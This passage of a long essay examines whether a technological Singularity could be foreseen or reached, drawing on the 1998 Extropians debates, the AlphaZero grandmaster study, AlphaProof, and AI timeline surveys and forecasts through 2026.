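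In his reply to another commenter, Vinge suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as intelligent and might take it for another force of nature. In some ways, this would make forecasting easier, because people can predict a natural force without understanding it. Harbour towns had tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides. But unlike the sea, a mind that knew what people expected of it could change its plans.

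### Goals and competitors

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity. He wrote that this is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot know about the later world, not just that they don't know now. If it were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since nobody could say which present actions would help. This is a good reason to hope that the claim is false, but it is not evidence against it.

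Bostrom also argued that people will create the first superintelligence and can influence what it values, and that its technology will be so powerful that the world will come to match those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when someone builds it, and work out what world each would lead to. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis because each set of values would put events on a track that they would follow to its end.

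Bostrom accepted that this would leave a lot unknown. Even if people knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, they might not be able to calculate which arrangement of matter would produce the most, and they would certainly not know what such pleasure felt like. In that respect, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but still predictable in many ways.

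The argument depends on the makers giving the machine the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom granted that this could go wrong, but only if somebody made a serious mistake. In 2014 he devoted much of *Superintelligence* to how easily people might make such a mistake. If the machine ended up with goals nobody had intended, knowing its makers' values would not help much in predicting what it would do.

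Another of his forecasts avoids this problem. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This does not depend on exactly what it wants, because it could use more matter and energy whether it cared about pleasure, mathematics or, in Bostrom's example, park benches. Arbital uses a similar example, a giant alien machine. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could recognise an efficient way to move electrical power without knowing what the power was for. People may therefore be able to predict a superior mind's methods, at least in outline, before they know its goals.

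If the colonisation forecast is right, a superintelligence that set out across the Milky Way a million years ago should already have arrived. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years wide, so a wave moving at half the speed of light would cross it in some 200,000 years. Many of its stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so a superintelligence could have set out that long ago. Nobody has seen one. Perhaps none has arisen in this galaxy, or perhaps Bostrom was wrong about what they do. Vinge had suggested that such civilisations might be so strange that people could not interact with them. Bostrom rejected this, and the lack of sightings does not show which of them was right.

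Bostrom also thought that economics would still apply if many independent agents competed, because an agent that wasted its resources would lose ground to one that did not, regardless of their internal makeup. But he suspected that there might not be several competing agents, so economics would apply only in a future he considered less likely.

### Limits that bind any mind

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, looked for something that would be true of any superintelligence. He thought people were asking too much of prediction. Before the 1996 American election, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the result was not unpredictable, because a well-informed person would have given Clinton a very high chance. Forecasting only requires judging some futures more likely than others, and one way to start is to rule some out.

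Physics rules out many possibilities. According to special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible for any mind. People can also discover new limits without discovering new physics. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

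Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen's example is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which gives a short description of an enormous network of logic gates and asks for the network's output. A one-page description can represent a network with more gates than there are atoms on Earth. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently, so a superintelligence running on one could not either.

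Vinge accepted the point. He recalled claiming, perhaps through one of his characters, that after the Singularity any goal would be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively. Nielsen had given him clear goals that would still be unattainable. But Nielsen admitted that his limits were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

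Anyone using Nielsen's method also has to distinguish proven limits from those people merely believe in. Around 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no way of multiplying two long numbers could do fundamentally better than the method taught in schools, in which doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. A careful forecaster might well have listed this among the limits no superintelligence could get around. Within a week of hearing the conjecture, a student named Anatoly Karatsuba found a method in which doubling the digits only triples the work. Nielsen's own example can't be overturned this way because it is a theorem.

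### Fog or a wall

Hanson criticized the comparison with goldfish for assuming that every creature is baffled by anything a few levels more intelligent than itself. Hanson thought the sciences of mind instead supported one important threshold, between narrow systems and those that can express and work out a very wide range of things. Humans crossed it when they acquired general language. On this view, goldfish do not understand people because goldfish cannot grasp anything abstract, and the size of the gap in intelligence matters little. Hanson pointed out that even some "really stupid" computer programs can take in almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail.

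He therefore thought that people could already understand a good deal about minds very different from their own, including minds more capable in many respects. He saw little reason to think that any new concepts they needed would be impossible to develop or explain. Researchers, for example, had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Vinge's own novels were further evidence. Vinge had used existing ideas about minds to imagine the Tines in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which are packs of doglike animals that share a single mind.

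Hanson thought our view of the future faded "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no point at which it suddenly stopped. People can predict a few broad features much further ahead than the details. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but anyone can say that next July will be warmer there than next January.

Damien Sullivan went further, seeing no reason why a person with enough time and interest could not follow a superintelligence, even one that found every theorem people had ever proved as obvious as counting. The superintelligence would start far ahead and explore much faster, but people can carry out any set of step-by-step instructions if they have enough paper, as a general-purpose computer can. The difference between a person and a superintelligence would therefore be like the difference between a small computer and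 a large one, not like the difference between a wristwatch and a computer. He thought that believing people were the wristwatches was purely a matter of faith. He conceded that he might never know if he was wrong, because someone incapable of grasping an idea would presumably not notice that it was missing.

Sullivan too quickly infers understanding from the ability to follow instructions. If Anna spent a thousand years reproducing three minutes of Deep Blue's calculations, she would know its move without necessarily seeing why the move was good. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 when he imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules in a book and never learns what the questions mean. Searle was arguing that computers do not understand, but his example also applies to a person copying the steps of a superior mind.

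Time is also a problem. Reading a million-page proof at two minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take more than eleven years. If the machine wrote another such proof every week, nobody could keep up, even if every page was clear. Sullivan accepted that beings who thought a thousand times faster might arise and "swamp us all", though he didn't think this inevitable. Hanson would answer that groups already understand things that none of their members do, and he thought humanity as a whole had no limit on the complexity it could handle. That may be true, but a group can be slow, and somebody still has to put the parts together before anyone can act on them.

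### What remained of the claim

In his replies to the critics, Vinge kept the strong claim only as an intuition and admitted that his reasons for it depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like. He also thought that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death", which suggests he did not consider them completely unknowable.

On 7 September 1998 Hanson told the list he was mostly persuaded that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and he shifted the dispute to timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would agree that the world of our descendants a billion years from now is very hard to imagine. Vinge's claim was radical because it put a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

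The speed of change affects how much people can know. If the world takes a billion years to become unrecognisable, each generation can understand the ones just before and after it, and can pass on what it has learned. If the change takes five years, the same people have to make sense of all of it. Vinge and Hanson could therefore agree on how strange the later world would be but disagree on how well people would cope.

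Nobody had much evidence in either direction. On the last day of the discussion, another commenter, Mitchell Porter, joked that he had found out what would happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, and could now confirm that a superintelligence would be "fundamentally incomprehensible to human beings".

### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

Machines have been better than people at chess for more than 25 years, so researchers can test how much strong players learn from something stronger. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for chess ideas that people did not have. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games.

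When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many lines of play and settles on the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues recorded its neural network's activity along the chosen line and along rejected lines. They then searched for patterns that distinguished the chosen line at every step, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

The candidate concepts then had to pass two tests. First, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to lack the concept but be able to learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Second, the concept had to fit positions from AlphaZero's games better than positions from games between people, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest and left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

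The pupils were four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four of the concepts. The grandmasters next studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but nobody named or explained the ideas behind them. They then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

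| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved. Results rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a small weakness that later allowed White to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Each part of the plan was familiar, but human players would not normally combine them this way, and the grandmaster called the general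 idea useful but "not natural".

The study is small, and no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for odder moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so they may have given some wrong answers because they didn't trust the move, not because they failed to see it.

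The filtering matters more for the dispute between Vinge and Hanson. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had already been taught successfully to another program, so the results are limited evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even then, they disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the final puzzles. Still, some of the best players in the world picked up ideas from a much stronger player without any explanation, which a goldfish could not do.

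### Checking, understanding and foreseeing

In chess, the grandmasters had to rely on AlphaZero's calculations to know which answer was right. In mathematics, people can check a machine's work without trusting the machine. They use proof checkers such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they care about, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

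In 2024 Google DeepMind's program AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. One was the contest's hardest problem, which only five students solved. People had translated the problems into Lean, so they knew exactly what the program had proved.

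People can check a result without understanding it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through nearly two thousand cases. Others have since confirmed the theorem with a proof checker, but many mathematicians remain dissatisfied because a long list of cases does little to explain why four colours are enough.

Mathematicians could follow AlphaProof's work. Timothy Gowers, who helped to mark it, understood the proof well enough to be impressed that the program had come up with a construction that was not obvious. But the problems were for school students and people already knew the answers, so they are a weak test of whether anyone could follow a much greater mind.

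Foreseeing a result is harder than understanding it afterwards. Experienced professionals did not foresee AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, and one commentator thought it was a mistake. Go players have since studied the move and can explain how it helped AlphaGo's position.

The storytelling sense denies only that people can foresee such things, which is also all Campbell needed for his rejection letter. In 2015, a novelist could have written about a machine astonishing a Go champion and described the commentators' shock quite well, but she could not have included the move itself. By 2017, she could have copied it from the record of the game.

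Vinge's stronger claim is that the later world would be intrinsically unknowable, which means that people could not understand a superintelligence's work even afterwards. The chess study is evidence against this for AlphaZero, but it is weaker evidence about minds much further ahead, because AlphaZero learned to win a game that people had invented. A superintelligence might spend most of its time on questions that nobody had thought of.

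It would also do many things that no program could check. Lean can confirm that a proof settles an Olympiad problem because mathematicians can state exactly what the problem asks. Nobody can state in formal logic what it would mean for a new constitution to succed, or for a plan to reorganise the world's hospitals to be good. People might understand such a plan completely and have to wait twenty years to find out whether it worked. In the meantime they would be like Yudkowsky's passenger on the way to the airport, but without his knowledge of where his friend wanted to go.

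## Can the Singularity be reached, or does it keep moving ahead?

In September 1998, in a reply to Lorrey, den Otter gave "30 years from now" as an example of when superintelligence might arrive. If treated as a forecast, that means September 2028, less than two years away as of December 2026. Lorrey held that the Singularity is always in the future. If Lorrey was right, it should be about as far off now as it was in 1998, at least for people who have kept up.

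Suppose the same well-informed people estimate the date of the Singularity every year. If it is an event with a fixed date, and they judge that date well, their estimate stays the same and the time left shrinks by a year each year. If it is a horizon, their estimate gets a year later each year and the time left stays roughly constant.

This test is imperfect because predicted dates are only opinions, and they may keep slipping just because forecasters keep making the same mistake. Enthusiasts have been saying since the 1950s that fusion power is a few decades away, but that doesn't mean fusion power inherently keeps moving ahead of us.

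### Dates that stayed where they were

Good was one of the first to predict a date, and he was wrong. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Vinge quoted that sentence in 1993 and was wary of repeating the mistake. He cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Readers can't tell whether a prediction of something "within thirty years" has failed unless they know when it was written. So after predicting superhuman intelligence within thirty years, Vinge added dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

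Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk at an AI conference, reported that friends now asked, "So Vernor, are we on schedule?" He answered that he still expected the Singularity in the same period, barring catastrophe. The end of that period, 2030, was 37 years away in 1993 and 20 years away in 2010, and it is four years away now. Vinge died in March 2024, at 79, before the question was settled.

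In 1993 Vernor Vinge wrote that if the Singularity was not going to happen, he expected improvements in hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work. The clock speeds of ordinary processors did stop rising at about that time, but manufacturers began running many processors side by side, and total computing power kept growing.

*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* gives about 2035 as the Extropians' most common guess for the Singularity. It also calculates that computers would take about 32 years from 1998 to catch up with the brain, which would be about 2030. It does not explain the five-year difference.

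A mistake in the brain estimate matters less than one might expect. If the brain is ten times more powerful than the writers thought, computers need another 3.3 doublings, which take less than seven years. The writers more likely overestimated the brain's power, because they assumed that every neuron fires at its peak rate of a thousand times a second. If neurons average about one firing a second, the estimate falls by a factor of a thousand and the date moves twenty years earlier, to about 2010.

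Hardware has run a little ahead of this schedule. The hundred PCs that the writers compared with one brain cost perhaps $150,000 in 1998. In 2023 the same sum bought about five of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could together process some 8 × 10¹⁶ bits a second by the FAQ's crude way of counting. That is most of the processing power the FAQ attributed to a brain, and it was available seven years early. No machine of 2023 could replace an engineer, but Vinge had expected a delay of this kind. He thought that the software would take false starts and experiments, and that self-aware machines would come only after hardware was well past a brain's power.

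A date calculated this way stays fixed because computers are catching up with the brain, which does not improve, so each year of progress shortens the wait by a year. In Lorrey's picture, the target rises as the observer does.

The predicted date can still change. In 1996, Yudkowsky's arithmetic put the Singularity in 2021. In the version Hanson quoted to the list two years later (among the posts selected by Finney and colleagues), computers would not match people until about 2035. Yudkowsky also made a conditional forecast. Given a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, he thought he could create a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He said that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". The forecast has never been tested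 because nobody gave him the project.

Kurzweil's dates have changed the least. In 2005 he expected human-level machines around 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he still gave 2045 in 2024. The 2029 date was 24 years away when he published it and is now three years away. This consistency doesn't show that his dates are right. Von Foerster's formula pointed to November 2026 from 1960 onwards, and nothing unusual happened on the predicted day.

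### Forecasts and lifetimes

Vinge and Kurzweil may have been unusually consistent, but some people suspect that forecasters' dates depend mainly on their ages. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected her colleagues' public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each colleague's date fell around the time he or she would turn seventy. Kelly later named a law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, according to which most hopeful predictions about future technology fall on the latest date that still lets the predictor live to see them come true.

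If the law held, each person's predicted date would stay the same, but the population's would keep moving later. A researcher aged 40 in 1990 would keep predicting about 2020 for the rest of her career, and one aged 40 in 2020 would keep predicting about 2050. Respondents to surveys taken thirty years apart would both times place the event thirty years ahead, even though no individual had changed their mind.

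Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on a much larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. The predictor's life expectancy could be estimated in 55 cases, and only 12 of those dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

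This is good evidence against the strict law, in which people expect to be rescued at the last minute. It does not test the looser claim that people place the event within their own lifetimes, since a woman of 40 who expects AI in 20 years places it within her lifetime but not near the end. The best-known forecasters fit the looser claim fairly well. Good would have been 84 at the end of the twentieth century, and Vinge would have been 86 at the end of 2030. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, but he expects medicine to extend his life.

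Armstrong and Sotala did find support for another old suspicion, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the next 75 years, only about 13 per cent would have fallen in that range, instead of more than a third. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern in how far ahead they put AI.

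The horizon view predicts that the Singularity will always seem the same distance away, but the usual explanation for this pattern is researchers' career incentives, not the limits of imagination. A prediction of twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work look important and late enough that nobody can prove it wrong before the researcher retires. Most of the predictions in the study fell outside the band around twenty years, and experts often disagreed by fifty years. The study is better evidence that forecasters had little skill of any kind than that the predicted date stays a constant distance away.

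Armstrong and Sotala had expected as much. People become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day, and nobody had ever seen a human-level machine. They also argued that people can schedule steady work reasonably well, but not work that needs a new insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers. They thought its age suggested that it probably would not be solved soon, but AI proved it fourteen years later.

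### How expert dates have moved

Surveys that repeat a question are better evidence than a collection of unrelated predictions. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds. One asks when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest round, gives the median answer from all four rounds.

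The forecasting website Metaculus asks its users when somebody will announce the first general AI system, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) compares their answers from 2022 and 2025.

| Who | When asked | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
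| Metaculus users | January 2022 | 2055 | 33 |
| Metaculus users | June 2025 | 2033 | 8 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the researchers' median forecast moved by only two years, almost as if the event had a fixed date. It then moved much earlier. By 2024 the median was 19 years earlier than in 2016, so the expected time left had fallen by more than three years for every year that passed. If the event were like a horizon, always the same distance away, the forecast would have moved eight years later over that period.

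The dates in these forecasts deserve less trust than the direction in which they are moving. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 replies, and it probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When the researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, their median was 2098, 56 years later than their median for every task. The date for occupations has also been moving earlier. It went from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

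*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a poll from the early 2010s in which the overall median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040. That is close to the latest survey's 2042, but the two polls had different respondents and used different definitions, so the similarity may be a coincidence rather than a sign that the forecast has held steady.

A careful forecaster's revisions should go in either direction about equally often, because anyone who expects to name an earlier date next year should name it now. All three revisions in the AI Impacts series went the same way, but that would happen by chance one time in four, so it is weak evidence on its own. Forecasts that people can already score give stronger evidence that forecasters had expected progress to be too slow.

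Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

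Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, even though he had been more bullish than most. He attributes the error partly to doubting that a recent speed-up would last and partly to misreading the scale. On an exponential curve, he says, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

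The worst forecast came from the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. In December 2024, their median date for an AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An AI solved such a problem less than two years later. The same researchers expected machines to beat people at every task by 2042. Taken at face value, the two answers imply that machines better than every mathematician would still need another twelve years to solve a problem of that kind.

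Todd found that most forecasters, himself included, had correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. So forecasters underestimated what machines can do in a laboratory but judged their effect on everyday life quite well, which is roughly what one would expect from More's argument about a Surge.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They started from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself might account for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Their earlier forecasts were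 less aggressive. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

If they are right, Vinge's window will have been wide enough by three years. But forecasts of this kind have a short track record, and a group that has just been surprised may overcorrect. A company could also spend years in a middle stage where it would very much not want to lose either its people or its machines.

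### Announcements that it has begun

Some people have stopped giving dates because they think the Singularity has started. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He seems to mean that there is no going back and that the crossing feels unremarkable, since he says the change is much less weird than people would have expected.

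Altman uses "singularity" in the growth sense. He describes a smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", the effect that led Kelly to conclude that no date on such a curve is special. Altman agrees about the curve but announces a start anyway, so he needs something else to mark it. His best candidate is the use of AI to do AI research, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The storytelling sense does not fit his usage, because he describes the 2030s freely and expects people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He also made checkable forecasts. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026, and they came. He said robots that do tasks in the real world may follow in 2027.

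In his July 2026 podcast announcement, Altman spoke of the arrival of superintelligence instead of the curve. "This is the moment," he said, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. That is hard to reconcile with his essay, in which the Singularity "happens bit by bit".

Musk has repeatedly said that the Singularity has begun. In a podcast interview that LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January, he said that humanity had entered it and called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon". Electrek (2026) also quotes him as saying that "2026 is the year of the Singularity". On 31 January, he wrote that a social network for AI agents showed "just the very early stages of the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported. In late July he wrote, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

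On 22 November, two days after the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, Musk went further. The headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." (The article itself has "undeniable", probably a result of translation.)

In January he used the growth sense, adding an event horizon to convey that nobody can go back. By November he meant that superintelligence existed, which is Vinge's cause of the Singularity. Both claims could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Until this year, his predicted dates had tended to move later as they approached. According to Electrek, in 2024 he expected artificial general intelligence by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when 2025 passed without it.

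The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied to Musk's November post that "we still don't have level 5 self-driving", meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere and in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. LeCun had been using the example of the teenage driver since at least 2022, so he was not doing what Lorrey would predict, which is always reserving "superhuman" for whatever machines cannot yet do. Musk had no agreed target to point to either. A proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years is superhuman mathematics, but whether it is superintelligence depends on how many other things a machine has to do better than people.

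Few researchers went as far as Musk. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, conducted in early October. The poll defined artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and about 22 per cent said it already existed. 26 per cent said that AI that improves itself with little human help existed, and only about 6 per cent said that superintelligence did. The sample is small, and the poll came before the Riemann proof, but it shows that specialists' answers can depend on which part of the Singularity a question covers.

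Others in the industry choose their words more carefully. Axios reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind places the world in "the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity itself is still ahead, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential". It also reports that AI was not yet fully self-improving in August, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

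Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the people announcing the Singularity has defined it, and tries several definitions. People can still switch the machines off, so growth has not escaped human control. People have also not merged with AI through implants, which Kurzweil expects to happen. Marcus doubts that the future has become any harder to foresee. He also applies Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, using ten tasks from an earlier bet of his, and by his count AI could do at most two.

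His method is sound, and his objections to the first two definitions hold up well. He arrived at his count of two in the summer, before the autumn's results in mathematics. His argument about foreseeing the future is weaker, because forecasters had predicted those results so badly. But being surprised by a test score is much milder than being unable to imagine the world in which it happens.

### The view that it is behind us

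A few people think the Singularity has already happened. In a 1998 message to the Extropians list titled "Singularity: been there, done that", Damien Sullivan credited language, money, writing and law with creating superhuman organisations, which he said can change shape far more easily than a person can. In the Second World War, he wrote, the market turned into a huge war machine, which then dissolved into civilian firms. Later another structure formed to send a small piece of itself to the Moon, and it broke up when nobody could sustain it. Sullivan was applying the test from the storytelling sense of the term, whether superhuman minds exist, and counting organisations as minds.

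The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued instead that the Singularity has already happened. His blog post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) takes its title from the term in relativity for all the events that could have affected the present. Shalizi identifies the Singularity with the Industrial Revolution and says that it was "over by the close of 1918". In his account, that period met each expectation people have of a Singularity. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to foresee. Human life, minds and societies changed beyond recognition. The old limits of space and time disappeared. News took about ten days to cross the Atlantic in 1860, but only minutes after engineers completed a lasting telegraph cable in 1866. People fused with machines, and markets and bureaucracies spread over the world as vast, inhuman systems that processed information.

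Shalizi combines several senses, mainly the growth sense and the idea of a transformed world. The world of 1918 had neither the unlimited lifespans that most users of the post-Singularity sense care about nor minds greater than human. Shalizi concedes the second point, describing markets and bureaucracies as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Vinge would have rejected the example for that reason. In his 2010 talk, four months before Shalizi's post, he said that the Singularity would differ in kind from the Industrial Revolution because the most important players afterwards would be more intelligent than people.

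Shalizi's example fits easily with Lorrey's view. A weaver of 1750 could not have pictured the world of 1918, so that world lay beyond the weaver's horizon. Later people passed that horizon but had horizons of their own. If the Singularity is a single event, however, Shalizi's version has a date, and historians can study it in archives.

### How to measure a horizon

Den Otter's kind of Singularity needs a test written in advance. In 2020, Musk and LeCun could have agreed on a list of tasks and on how many of them a single system would have to do better than the best humans. They would then have known in November 2026 whether superintelligence had arrived, without arguing about what the word means.

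The horizon has to be measured differently, by how far ahead people can predict. Each year, a panel working without help from AI could be given a large set of questions that will be resolved one, two, three or more years later. The penalty for each forecast is the square of its error. If a forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance, the penalty is 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The panel's sight distance is the longest lead time at which it still clearly beats a simple rule, such as assuming that present trends continue.

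Suppose the 2027 panel can see four years ahead, to 2031. If the 2029 panel can see only two years ahead, also to 2031, the limit appears to be fixed at that date. If it can still see four years ahead, to 2033, the limit is moving. A second panel using the best AI available would test Lorrey's claim that people who enhance their abilities keep their distance from the limit while others fall behind. Meteorologists already measure their forecasts in a similar way, and the range of useful weather forecasts has grown by about a day per decade.

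Parts of such a programme exist. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, all three groups forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three to four hours. Todd reports that AI had reached three hours by April.

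One-year forecasts can be much more accurate. Epoch AI compared a set of forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low. In mid-2025, most of Todd's panel expected a FrontierMath score below 32 per cent even by the end of 2026. So the difference between two groups of forecasters can be larger than the effect of forecasting a year further ahead, and the measurement works only if the same kind of people answer every time.

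It would also be slow, because nobody can score a four-year forecast until the four years have passed. If there is a wall in 2031, the first panel's results would arrive just as people reached it.

A panel can also answer only the questions somebody thought to ask, and Vinge worried about developments nobody would think of. As a second check, independent judges in 2032 could list the fifty most important developments since 2027 and count how many appeared in the original questions. If that share stayed about the same from one round to the next, people would be keeping up with change. If it fell towards zero while the panel's scores on its own questions stayed good, the forecasters would be predicting a shrinking part of the world well and missing the rest.

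## How the name has shaped the discussion

Such a panel would need people willing to guess about a very strange world. In 1998 several commenters on Vinge's idea complained that talk of the Singularity had discouraged enthusiasts from guessing.

### "The Will of God"

Sandberg aimed the complaint at the Transcension, the first of his three meanings of the word. He wrote that many discussions stop when somebody says that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity, just as believers stop an inquiry by saying "It is the Will of God". He thought this version the most dangerous because people easily took it for destiny and felt helpless. Bostrom wrote that making unpredictability part of the definition tends to create "a mental block". Nielsen described a "Defeatist Hypothesis", that new technology will make everything physically possible, so there is no point in predicting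 anything.

Hanson blamed the word "unknowable" in particular for keeping many intelligent people from thinking seriously past a certain point, and said Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge didn't quite do that, but he said he liked to speculate about superhumans himself.

None of them gave a detailed example, but the archive of the Extropians list has one from two years earlier. Members had been discussing what it would cost to revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky, then 17, put the cost at zero, because revival would come after the Singularity, when everything would cost effectively nothing. Somebody objected that "there is no heaven, there will be no Singularity", and that the concept could easily lead to cultishness and passivity. Yudkowsky replied on 2 December 1996 that there was no use discussing anything that happens in a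 world with transhumans, because "They'll solve it in seconds."

Yudkowsky denied that this made anyone passive, since people still had to create those minds, and quickly. He saw artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and ways of raising human intelligence as problems for the present. He thought other questions belonged after the Singularity and needed only the briefest answers. One was whether the "Powers", Vinge's name for godlike minds, would be ethical, which he answered with "of course".

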